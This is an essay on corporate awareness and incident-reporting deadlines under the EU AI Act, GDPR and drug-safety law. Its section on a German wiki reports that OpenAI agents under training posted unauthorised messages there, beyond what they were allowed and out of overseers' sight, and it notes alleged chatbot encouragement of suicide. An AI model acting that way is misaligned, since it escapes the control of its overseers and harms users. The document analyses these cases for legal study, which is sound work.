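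### Can a company know what none of its employees knows?

The appeals court in the Bank of New England case wrote as if pieces of information held by different employees, added together, were knowledge in the ordinary sense. Philosophers disagree about whether they are.

In *Social Knowing* (2010), Alexander Bird argues that a group can know something that no living member has in mind. He imagines a scientist who publishes a discovery in a small journal. Years later the scientist is dead, and the few people who read the paper have died or forgotten it. Then a researcher in another field searches the indexes, finds the paper and uses it. Bird holds that the scientific community knew the result all along, because it was stored where anyone who needed it could find it. A company's incident database stores information in much the same way. But Bird's scientist had completed the discovery, whereas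 on 4 March nobody at the chest-pain company had connected the update with the heart attack. His example therefore better supports counting forgotten files as part of a company's knowledge than counting conclusions nobody has drawn.

Jennifer Lackey rejects this view in *Socially Extended Knowledge* (2014) and *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021). She argues that an agent can act on what it knows. A group whose members have all forgotten a fact, or have never put its parts together, can't act on it, so at most it was in a position to know. If such a group does harm, the right criticism is that it *should* have known.

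Bird and Lackey could both accept 4 March as the date of awareness. On Bird's view, a regulator would have to show that the information was on file and easy to retrieve. On Lackey's, it would have to show constructive knowledge, meaning that a reasonably careful company would have connected the two entries by then. Lackey's standard is harder to prove but fairer to a company with thousands of entries, and her description seems more accurate when no employee has drawn the conclusion.

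Christian List and Philip Pettit approach the question through voting, in *Group Agency* (2011). They show that a group can reach a judgement that every one of its members rejects. Suppose that the company asks three people whether a heart attack is reportable, and that it is reportable only if all three conditions in the table hold:

| Member | Was the patient seriously harmed? | Was the tool's score wrong? | Did the doctor rely on it? | Reportable? |
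|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee members vote directly on whether the event is reportable, they unanimously decide that it is not. If they vote on each condition and apply the rule to the results, they find the event reportable, because each condition passes by two votes to one. List and Pettit's result concerns judgements, which can be wrong, so it does not prove that the committee knows anything. But it does mean that a company can change its date of awareness by changing how its incident committee votes, without anyone learning anything new.

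### Twitter's missing days

Large companies are usually groups of companies, and the one with the legal duty may be the last to find out. The Irish Data Protection Commission dealt with this in its December 2020 decision on Twitter. Twitter International Company, an Irish subsidiary, was the controller for European users and had to report breaches. Its parent, Twitter Inc. in San Francisco, processed the data for it. A bug made some users' private tweets public when they changed their email address on an Android phone. The bug affected at least 88,726 people in Europe.

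| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2018 | A contractor running Twitter's programme for outside bug reports receives a report of the bug |
| 29 December | The contractor passes its assessment to Twitter Inc. |
| 2 January 2019 | Twitter Inc.'s security team reads it, suspects a privacy problem and alerts the lawyers |
| 3 January | The lawyers decide to treat it as an incident |
| 4 January | Twitter Inc. starts its incident procedure, but staff forget to include the data protection officer |
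| 7 January | The officer hears of the bug at a meeting, and through the officer the Irish subsidiary does too |
| 8 January | The subsidiary notifies the Irish regulator |

The subsidiary argued that it became aware on 7 January and reported a day later. This was a reasonable argument, because a controller is normally aware once its processor has told it. The regulator decided that the subsidiary should have been aware by 3 January, which made the report about two days late. It held that a controller must make sure its processor will tell it promptly, and gets no extra time to report if that arrangement fails. The regulator fined the subsidiary €450,000 for reporting late and documenting the breach poorly. Twitter blamed the delay on its staffing between Christmas and New Year.

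This is constructive knowledge, and it is milder than the rule for US device makers. The regulator chose the day on which people qualified to judge the bug had done so, rather than 26 December, when the contractor knew, or 29 December, when the assessment reached the parent.

The decision may not help much with AI systems whose harms occur where the customer uses them. Twitter Inc. worked for the subsidiary, and the GDPR required it to report breaches to the subsidiary. A hospital that uses a diagnostic tool does not work for the tool's provider. It has its own duty to inform the provider under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, but if it fails to do so, it's hard to see why the provider should count as aware.

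### OpenAI and the German wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing used a little-visited German wiki as a message board, which nobody had authorised. No regulator has published a finding on when OpenAI became aware of this. The public record consists of website logs, anonymous sources and OpenAI's own statements:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | The agents' first successful post |
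| June | A moderator of the wiki notices the posts and starts deleting them |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco start browsing the site |
| 22 June | The posting stops |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the pages |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their report, and Reuters reports that OpenAI officials already knew |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges that it did not disclose the episode publicly |
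| 7 September | The European Commission confirms that it has a report from OpenAI |

The May and June dates come from the researchers' report, as summarised in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the July breach of Hugging Face. Four people said some investigators had wanted to look more widely into the agents' activity but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers.

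OpenAI denied to Reuters that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, that a report on the Hugging Face breach would not have included it, and that the company had acted in good faith. According to *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI did not say in its later public statement what it had known or when. The Commission would not give the date of OpenAI's report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it before or after the press coverage.

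The visits of 21 June are the best evidence that OpenAI became aware early. The posting stopped the next day, which is probably not a coincidence. But a network address shows only that somebody at OpenAI opened the site, and the visitor may not have understood what the posts were. If any employee's knowledge counts and that visitor did understand them, a 15-day deadline would have ended on 6 July. If only senior officials' knowledge counts, "weeks" before 4 September might mean that OpenAI became aware in August. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked in a letter how OpenAI failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages over several weeks. That is compatible with Reuters' account, because the company could have missed the posts while they were appearing and learned of them afterwards.

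OpenAI may also have had no fixed deadline. It signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the episode fits neither category cleanly (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

OpenAI attributes the difference to how it classified the two events. It had historically treated misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what people intended, as a research question to write up in publications, SiliconANGLE reports. It handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and says it told the public the next day. It also informed the EU's AI Office, according to Bastians and Herbosch. If this explanation is right, OpenAI disclosed the breach quickly but not the other event because news of them went to different departments. A rule that counts only the security team's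 knowledge would benefit companies that send news of misalignment to other departments.

"The next day" also needs a starting point. In an August letter, Texas congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI had failed to detect the Hugging Face incident for several days (Representative Casar's office, 2026). After reading the investigators' reports, Casar (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and that the tests had continued both times. OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, so it cannot have counted "the next day" from the first alert. Casar also quotes a footnote from OpenAI's 31 August reply to him, which mentions "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". Someone at OpenAI therefore knew of some earlier activity four days before the Reuters story, although the quoted words do not identify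 the wiki.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times summary of emails in which two employees told executives before the breach that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. Even if the summary is accurate, the emails would not start a reporting deadline, because the employees knew of a risk and the deadline depends on knowing of an event. The emails would matter more to a claim that OpenAI should have noticed the event sooner.

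OpenAI's corporate structure resembles Twitter's. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of its most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. If researchers in San Francisco knew of a harm in June and the Irish company heard in August, OpenAI could argue that it became aware in August. The Twitter decision suggests that a European regulator would be unsympathetic to that argument, but the decision rests on the GDPR's rules for processors, and the AI Act has no close equivalent for companies in the same group.

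On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, under which any employee may flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI promises to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, with longer for complex cases involving other companies (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The procedure should help reports reach senior staff. It also creates a dated record of who raised what, which would make it harder for the company to argue later that nobody knew.

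### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged and banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. It said the account's activity had not met its threshold for contacting the police.

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California federal court on 21 September 2026. They allege that OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders declined. No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI had not responded to the substance of any of the Tumbler Ridge cases by that date, according to Sharma (2026) in *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

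The duty at issue also differs from one triggered by awareness of harm that has already occurred, because the plaintiffs say OpenAI should have warned of violence that had not happened yet. They rely on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. No court has applied that duty to an AI company. In June 2025 there was no death or injury to report, so a law such as Article 73 would not have required anything.

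The case is still useful for thinking about attribution. If the allegations are true, the leaders knew what the reviewers knew about the account, but the two groups disagreed about how dangerous its owner was. Rules about whose knowledge counts cannot easily resolve such a disagreement, because it is unclear whether a company "knows" of a danger that its reviewers believe in and its leaders do not. The US device rules avoid this difficulty because awareness depends only on whether an employee has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. A manager who disagrees with the employee cannot undo the company's awareness, although a regulator or a court may later find that the information did not reasonably suggest such an event.

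### Is an unread flag knowledge?

People at OpenAI looked at the Tumbler Ridge account, but many automated flags never reach a human reviewer. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages they are supposed to check. If a detector flags a conversation in March and somebody first reads it in June, it is unclear whether the company became aware in March or June.

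One argument for March is that the company chose the detector to do an employee's job. If a human moderator had read the conversation and marked it as dangerous, an any-employee rule would count that moderator's knowledge as the company's. It would be odd if the company could know less by replacing the moderator with software that marks the same conversation. Lord Hoffmann's point about inattentive boards also applies, because if only flags that someone has read count, a company gains time by leaving them unread. Bird's account of group knowledge also favours March, since the flag is on file for anyone who looks.

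The main argument for June is that most flags are wrong. Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 contain a real plan for violence. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will produce about 100,000 flags a day, of which 90 are right. The chance that a flagged conversation is dangerous is then less than one in a thousand, far short of a reasonable possibility, let alone reasonable certainty. Counting each flag as awareness would start 100,000 deadlines a day and penalise companies for installing detectors.

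Judges in Singapore disagreed over a similar problem in a contract dispute. In 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led a trading firm's software to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and one issue in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) was whether the trading firm had known that the buyers were making a mistake. The software had followed fixed instructions, so most of the judges in the Court of Appeal looked at what its programmer had known when writing it, and found no such knowledge. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious. By analogy, a company would not be aware of an unread flag under the majority's approach, but under Mance's it would be if any sensible person reading the flag would have seen the problem.

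Mance's test seems better for reporting duties, provided that the company gets time to review its alerts. The EDPB already treats an alarm from a controller's own systems as the start of a short investigation. A rule for AI providers could allow a fixed number of days to review a flag, then treat the company as knowing whatever a competent reviewer would have seen. Reviewing two alerts in nine days, like those of 27 June and 5 July, would take almost no staff time. Reviewing 100,000 flags a day, at two minutes each, would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. Some companies could afford that, but others would probably make their detectors less sensitive.

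The case for counting the flag as the company's knowledge immediately is stronger when software has already acted on it. If a system suspends an account or stops a test because of a flag, the company has used the information, so even Lackey's objection that nobody could act on it is much weaker. It would be strange for a company to use a flag to protect its service and then deny, when the deadline arrives, that it knew anything. However, a company may sensibly suspend an account on weak evidence, because it can restore the account the next day. So an automatic suspension is a good reason to shorten the time allowed for review, but it doesn't by itself show that the company knew of a harm.

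## Knowing of a harm and knowing that the AI system caused it

A company can know that one of its users died without knowing whether its product contributed to the death. Article 73 of the EU AI Act leaves unclear whether a provider's 15 days to report begin when it learns of the harm or when it learns that its system caused it. A provider must report immediately once it finds a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of a serious incident. But the Act defines a serious incident as one that *led to* a death or another listed harm. On a literal reading, a provider becomes aware of a serious incident only when it knows the cause, and at that point it must report immediately anyway, so the 15-day limit would have very little effect.

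### Two readings of Article 73

On one reading, the *harm reading*, the 15 days run from the day the provider learns of the harm, whether or not it knows the cause. On another, the *link reading*, they run only once the provider also knows that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) takes the link reading, describing the deadlines as starting after the provider has established a causal link or sees a reasonable likelihood of one.

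Suppose an AI system for ranking emergency calls, which is on the Act's high-risk list, ranks a stroke as non-urgent, and the ambulance takes an hour to arrive. On 1 June 2028, the provider hears that the patient has lasting brain damage, and its engineers start investigating the call.

| What the engineers find | Latest report, harm reading | Latest report, link reading |
|---|---|---|
| A probable link, on 5 June | 16 June | 20 June |
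| A probable link, on 20 June | 16 June | 5 July |
| Nothing conclusive | 16 June | No deadline |

A provider can gain time by investigating slowly under the link reading, but not under the harm reading. The harm reading needs some limit, though, because a provider can't sensibly report every death it hears about. In a typical year, roughly 75,000 of any 10 million people die, nearly all for reasons unconnected with the software they use.

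The wording of Article 73 gives the harm reading some support. The article refers to a causal link "between the AI system and the serious incident". That phrase would be redundant if "serious incident" included the causal link, so the legislators were probably using the term loosely for the harmful event. The provider's duty to investigate also comes after the report. The European Commission's draft guidance takes a similar approach to disruptions of critical infrastructure, which count as serious incidents only if they are irreversible. Under the draft, a provider that still can't tell after two days whether a disruption is irreversible should send an initial report anyway. The Commission therefore accepts that a reporting period can run before the provider has confirmed every part of the definition, although the draft does not extend this to causation.

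The main argument for the link reading is the definition itself, since courts normally give a defined term its defined meaning. A second argument comes from Article 87(7) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable to report it within the deadline anyway. The AI Act follows that regulation closely but has no such rule, and a provider could argue that the legislators left it out on purpose. They amended the Act in July 2026 without settling the matter. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks up the amendments, shows no change to these deadlines. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments do mean that providers under the exclusive supervision of the Commission's AI Office, including many that build a system on their own general-purpose model, will report to that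 office. The same ambiguous deadlines will apply to those reports.

The two readings differ less when someone dies, because the provider must then report as soon as it *suspects* a causal relationship, and no later than 10 days after becoming aware.

A workable compromise would start the period when the provider knows of the harm and of some fact connecting its system to that harm. In the stroke case, the provider would need to know from the log that the software ranked this patient's call. This would exclude the thousands of unrelated deaths without delaying the deadline until the engineers finish investigating. Taylor Wessing's wording could be read to allow this, because the firm refers to becoming aware of a "potentially serious incident".

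### Indirect causes in the Commission's draft

The draft's causal test is whether the harm would have occurred without the incident. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, calls this a "but for" test. The test applies to the harm "in its concrete form", so a system that only brings a harm forward still causes it. If a wrong score leads a patient to have a stroke at 70 instead of 75, the score caused the stroke at 70.

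An AI system can also cause harm indirectly, even when a human decision comes between its output and the harm. In one of the draft's examples, a system misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. In another, a recruitment system discards good candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer looks only at the remaining CVs.

The draft limits indirect causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes harm from users' unexpected errors. Harm is therefore covered if a doctor trusts a wrong score from the system, but probably not if the doctor enters another patient's data, unless such mix-ups are common enough for the provider to expect them.

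Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the draft for assuming that one failure of one system causes one harm, although several AI systems may interact and their effects may add up. The criticism is fair, and "but for" tests have a well-known weakness in such cases. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if either of two scoring systems flags the applicant, and both wrongly flag the same person. If only one system had made the error, the bank would still have refused the loan, so under the test neither system caused the refusal.

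A less obvious gap is that the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, so a system that harms people while working exactly as intended may have had no incident. The draft reproduces in a footnote a broader definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's definition covers harm from the *use* of an AI system as well as from a malfunction, and it includes a "series of events" and harm to "groups of people". The Commission says it wants to align with the OECD where possible. Because the Act doesn't define "incident", the final guidance could move closer to the OECD's definition without new legislation.

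### General and specific causation

Lawyers who deal with medicines and poisons distinguish two kinds of causation. *General causation* means that a product raises the rate of a harm among the people exposed to it. *Specific causation* means that it caused the harm in a particular case. Smoking causes lung cancer, for example, but some smokers with lung cancer would have developed it anyway. The distinction matters much less for mesothelioma, a cancer that is very rare without exposure to asbestos. If an asbestos worker has it, asbestos is almost certainly the cause.

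The relative risk (RR) gives a rough way to get from one to the other. If a group would have had 100 cases without the system, it has 100 × RR with it, and 100 × (RR − 1) of those are extra. The share of all cases that are extra is therefore

(RR − 1) / RR

Epidemiologists call this the *probability of causation*, because a case picked at random has that chance of being one of the extra ones.

| Relative risk | Probability of causation |
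|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% |
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 20 | 95% |

Some American courts use the 50% row as a rule of thumb, because a plaintiff must show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), families relied on statistics to argue that a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. Under that standard, a federal appeals court required them to show that the drug more than doubled the risk.

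The formula assumes, among other things, that the comparison between users and non-users is fair. If lonely people are more likely both to use a companion chatbot and to become depressed, the relative risk will be too high, and so will the probability of causation.

The formula also assumes that the system prevents no cases. Suppose 1,000 people would have fallen ill without the system, which protects 300 of them but makes 500 others ill. The total is then 1,200 cases, so the relative risk is 1.2 and the formula gives 17% as the share of cases the system caused. The actual share is 500 of the 1,200, or 42%.

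The epidemiologist Sander Greenland pointed out in *Relation of Probability of Causation to Relative Risk and Doubling Dose* (1999) that the formula can also miss cases that an exposure merely brings forward. A heart attack in March that would otherwise have happened in October adds nothing to the year's total, but under the Commission's "concrete form" wording the system still caused it. With a fair comparison, then, the formula gives a minimum for the average case, though many people who use it in court treat it as the exact figure.

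### Ten million users and no reportable incident

Suppose a system has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 would suffer a certain serious illness each year without it. The relative risk is 1.2, so there are 1,200 cases a year, 200 of them extra. Each of the 1,200 patients has only about a 17% chance of being one of the 200. Assume that the system counts as high-risk and that the provider knows all these figures. It might reason case by case, as in the chest-pain example:

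1. A serious incident is a harm to a particular person that the system led to.
2. To be aware of one, the provider must be able to point to a case that the system is reasonably likely to have caused.
3. In every case, the chance that the system caused it is 17%.
4. A 17% chance is not a reasonable likelihood.
5. Therefore the provider is aware of no serious incident.

The 17% in the third step is an average over all cases. Suppose all the extra cases occur among the 1 million heaviest users. They would have had 100 cases without the system and have 300 with it, so their relative risk is 3 and the probability of causation is 67%. The other 9 million users have 900 cases, none caused by the system, and the overall relative risk is still 1.2. A provider that records how much each person uses its product can check for this pattern. It may find 300 cases that were each more likely than not caused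 by the system, although about 100 of them would have occurred without it.

Whether 17% is too low depends on the harm. For a death, suspicion is enough. English judges define suspicion as a possibility that is more than fanciful, and a 17% chance is far more than that. For other harms, the provider has a stronger case that 17% is too low. The Act does not define "reasonable likelihood", and the draft's causal test uses "reasonably likely" and "more probable" as if they meant the same thing. A 17% chance is clearly not "more probable", and few people would call it "reasonably likely".

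The argument's weakest step is the claim that the provider must be able to identify a case its system caused. The philosopher W. V. Quine noted in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956) that believing there are spies is very different from believing of some particular person that they are a spy. Most of us believe only the first. Similarly, the provider can't name a single victim but knows that there are about 200. If there were independently a one-in-six chance that the system caused each of the 1,200 cases, the probability that it caused none of them would be about 1 in 10^95.

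Article 73 does not make clear which kind of knowledge it requires. The provider must report to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred, which suggests an event that someone can locate. But the draft lets a provider who doesn't know the location use the deployer's place of business instead. The Commission also says that reports should help authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns", which would be harder if 200 extra illnesses a year never had to be reported.

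The assumption that every harmed person is a separate incident is doubtful too. The Act's definition starts with an incident or malfunction *of the system*, and one malfunction can lead to many harms. If the extra cases began with a faulty update in March, the provider knows which malfunction led to them, even though it doesn't know which patients were affected. It could send one report about the update. This seems the best way to fit a statistical harm into Article 73 as it stands, but it doesn't work for a system that raises the risk while performing as designed.

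So the provider's argument fails if people died, if a malfunction explains the rise, or if usage data show that a group is at much higher risk. It still has force when the illness is serious but not fatal, the system works as intended, and the provider knows only the overall rate, and such cases are not rare.

A real provider would also be less certain than this one. It would have an estimate of the relative risk with a margin of error, and might need months of data to tell 1,200 cases from 1,000. Sending the regulator all 1,200 case files without the comparison would not help much either, because 1,000 of the patients would have fallen ill anyway. Drug regulators do collect reports of individual suspected cases, but they have methods for finding the pattern in them.

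### *Matrixx* and statistical significance

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a case about disclosure to investors, the US Supreme Court rejected a rule that reports of harm matter only if they show a statistically significant rise. A rise in harm is usually called statistically significant if a rise that large had less than a 5% chance of arising by luck. A provider might prefer a similar rule for deciding when it must act, because it would be simpler.

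Matrixx sold Zicam, a zinc cold remedy applied inside the nose, which accounted for about 70% of the company's sales. From 1999, doctors told Matrixx about users who had lost their sense of smell. In September 2003, researchers presented the case of a man who felt severe burning in his nose after using Zicam and immediately lost his sense of smell. They also reported ten other users with similar symptoms. A month later, Matrixx told investors that the brand was poised for growth. After a television programme covered the problem in February 2004, Matrixx's share price fell by almost a quarter in a day.

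Investors sued Matrixx, saying it had misled them by leaving out the reports. Matrixx replied that the reports couldn't matter to a reasonable investor because there were too few to show a statistically significant increase. The Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Sotomayor wrote that doctors and regulators often act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, so investors may reasonably care about it too. But she added that the mere existence of such reports isn't enough, since every drug company receives reports of people who fell ill after taking its product. Their importance depends on their source, content and context. In this case, several doctors had described the same unusual symptom, and earlier research had linked zinc to loss of smell.

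The Court did not decide that Zicam had harmed anyone, because the case was at an early stage, at which judges assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The case also concerned what investors would want to know, which may fall far short of proof of causation and can even include a rumour that turns out to be wrong. *Matrixx* therefore doesn't establish when an AI provider's 15 days start, but its reasoning makes it harder to defend a policy of ignoring complaints until they are statistically significant.

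Comparing Zicam with the 10-million-user example also shows that statistical significance has little to do with specific causation. If the provider knew the baseline of 1,000 exactly, luck would produce 1,200 cases less than once in a hundred million years. Yet despite this highly significant rise, the probability that the system caused an average case is still 17%. The Zicam researchers had no usable rate, but the man whose nose burned and who then immediately lost his sense of smell is by himself fairly persuasive evidence that Zicam caused his loss.

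### Lawsuits over suicides after chatbot use

The evidence in the lawsuits over suicides after chatbot use is closer to that in the Zicam case. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death that April. They also allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

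OpenAI denied in its November 2025 answer that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards.

The litigation has grown since then. In June 2026, after several similar cases, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over her daughter's suicide, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). In October, the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Character.AI, another chatbot company, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' claims, including one over the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida, so no jury decided what had caused that death.

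These lawsuits are about specific causation, and the plaintiffs have better evidence of it than most people who sue over a drug. They have transcripts showing what the chatbot wrote, when, and how the person replied, whereas a blood test can't show what a pill did to someone's thinking. General causation is much less clear. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or roughly 900 in every 10 million. Any widely used chatbot will therefore have many users who die by suicide for unrelated reasons, and a growing number of lawsuits doesn't show that the suicide rate among users has risen. Showing that would require comparing deaths among users and similar non-users. OpenAI has published figures on users in distress, but they describe conversations rather than deaths.

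A person's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant but don't settle whether a chatbot caused their death, because a death can have two causes, each of them necessary. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that the chatbot drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His illness and the chatbot's replies may both have been necessary for the attempt. But his illness makes it harder to know what would have happened without the chatbot.

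The causal chain is simpler in another case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. If she followed the schedule and died of a seizure, a doctor could probably say whether the reduction caused her death without statistics about other users.

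OpenAI's argument about misuse would be weak under the Commission's draft, which covers misuse that a provider can reasonably foresee. A company that builds a detector for messages about self-harm has foreseen that people will write them. The draft's description of an incident would help OpenAI more. *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (CBS News, 2026) reports on a lawsuit in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. If she is right, the system may have done what its designers built it to do, without malfunctioning.

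Article 73 wouldn't normally apply to these deaths even if they happened in the EU after 2027, because a general chatbot isn't on the high-risk list. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is more relevant, because its deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of its model's *involvement*. This is close to the compromise suggested above for Article 73. A lawsuit that names the victim and quotes the conversations should be enough to make a provider aware of that involvement. Under the link reading, a company that sincerely denies causing the death might never become aware of a serious incident, even if many families sued it.

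Companies have a strong incentive to deny that their AI system caused a harm, because a report that admits a reasonable likelihood of causation could become evidence for the plaintiffs. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out that consumer organisations can now also bring collective actions under the AI Act. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear to providers of general-purpose models that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That is logically right, since a reasonable likelihood is less than the proof a civil court requires, and a company could report a death and still win the lawsuit over it. But the Commission can't control how a jury in San Francisco would interpret the report.

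## How drug safety finds harms that no single report reveals

Long before AI providers existed, drug companies had to deal with extra illnesses that show up only in the total, like the 200 in the example of the 10 million users. *Pharmacovigilance*, the monitoring of medicines for harm, has two steps. Doctors, patients and companies report individual suspected cases, without having to show that the medicine was responsible. Regulators and companies then search the reports for patterns. A company has days to pass on a serious case, but judging a pattern can take months.

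### What makes a report valid

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) lists four elements that every report on a single case must contain:

- an identifiable reporter;
- an identifiable patient;
- at least one suspected adverse reaction;
- the medicine concerned.

Suppose a pharmacist emails a company to say that a 62-year-old woman was taken to hospital with a swollen throat after starting the company's blood-pressure tablets. The email contains all four elements. The company doesn't need the woman's name, because her age or sex is enough to show that she exists.

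The day the company has all four elements is *day zero*. EU law then allows 15 days to report a serious reaction, such as one that kills the patient or puts them in hospital, and 90 days to report other reactions. Module VI of the EU's good pharmacovigilance practices sets out the procedure. An international standard, the European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), supplements it. EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026) gave companies until 18 September 2026 to adapt to the new standard.

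Under the standard, the company knows something once any of its staff, or any contractor acting for it, knows it. If the pharmacist had not mentioned the patient, day zero would be the day the company learned that detail, and the company would have to try to obtain it. Later medical information about the same patient starts a new period for a follow-up report.

An unprompted report counts as a suspicion that the medicine caused the reaction, even if the reporter does not mention a cause. The company may add its own opinion, but disagreeing does not postpone the reporting deadline. This rule avoids the uncertainty in Article 73 of the AI Act about whether the reporting period starts with the harm or with the causal link.

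The threshold for reporting is higher when a company gathers the information itself, for instance in a study or a patient support programme. The company then reports a case only if it or the original reporter sees at least a reasonable possibility that the product caused the harm. A company that regularly asks thousands of patients about their health will hear of many illnesses that have nothing to do with its product. A chatbot provider that stores every conversation is in much the same position. A rule that requires reporting on suspicion alone would therefore suit complaints to an AI provider better than all the conversations in its logs.

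Under the standard, if a patient describes a reaction on the company's own website, day zero is the day the post contains the four elements, whether or not anyone at the company has read it. Companies must screen their own sites often enough to meet the deadline, but they do not have to search sites that other people run. For an AI provider, the closest equivalent to the patient's post is a complaint typed into its own help page. An automated flag is weaker evidence, because no person has yet claimed that anything went wrong.

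Harm that shows up only in statistics does not fit this system. EMA gives "Twenty patients experienced…" as an example of a message that is not yet a case, because it does not identify any specific patient. If a hospital tells a company that it has seen twenty more heart attacks than usual since it started using a drug, the 15-day period does not begin. The company should ask for details of the patients, and it should tell regulators "as soon as possible" about any finding that may change the balance between the drug's benefits and risks. The standard sets no number of days for this.

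### From reports to a signal

Reports from across the EU go into the EudraVigilance database, which regulators and companies search for signals. A *signal* is information that suggests a new or changed link between a medicine and a harm. The information is strong enough to justify investigation but does not prove the link. A rise in the frequency of a known side effect can also be a signal.

EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) describes how a signal moves through the system:

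| Step | Who decides | Question | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | EMA, national regulators or companies | Does anything in the data stand out? | No deadline, but a search at least every six months |
| Validation | Whoever detected the signal | Is there enough evidence to justify further analysis? | No deadline |
| Confirmation | A lead regulator | Should the EU's drug-safety committee examine it? | 30 days |
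| Analysis and prioritisation | The committee | How urgent is it, and who should assess it? | At a committee meeting |
| Assessment | The committee, with data from companies | Is there a new or changed risk? | Normally two months for the data and two for the assessment |
| Action | The committee recommends, other authorities follow up | Does the medicine need a warning, a study or a restriction? | Depends on the measure |

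A signal normally takes five or six months to get from validation to a recommendation, and the committee can ask for several rounds of data. Regulators can act sooner if patients may be in danger.

During validation, an assessor reads the individual reports as well as counting them. A case is more persuasive if the reaction began soon after the patient took the medicine, ended when the patient stopped taking it, and returned when the patient took it again. The assessor also looks for other possible causes, a plausible biological mechanism, and a stronger reaction at higher doses. If the evidence is weak, the assessor sets the signal aside, but may reconsider it if new reports arrive.

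Companies have much less time to report an *emerging safety issue*, a danger so serious that regulators may have to act at once. One of EMA's examples is a study that finds an unexpectedly high rate of deaths. The company must notify regulators within three working days of establishing that the finding meets the definition. Awareness of a statistical harm can therefore trigger a reporting deadline, but only after the company has concluded that the finding qualifies.

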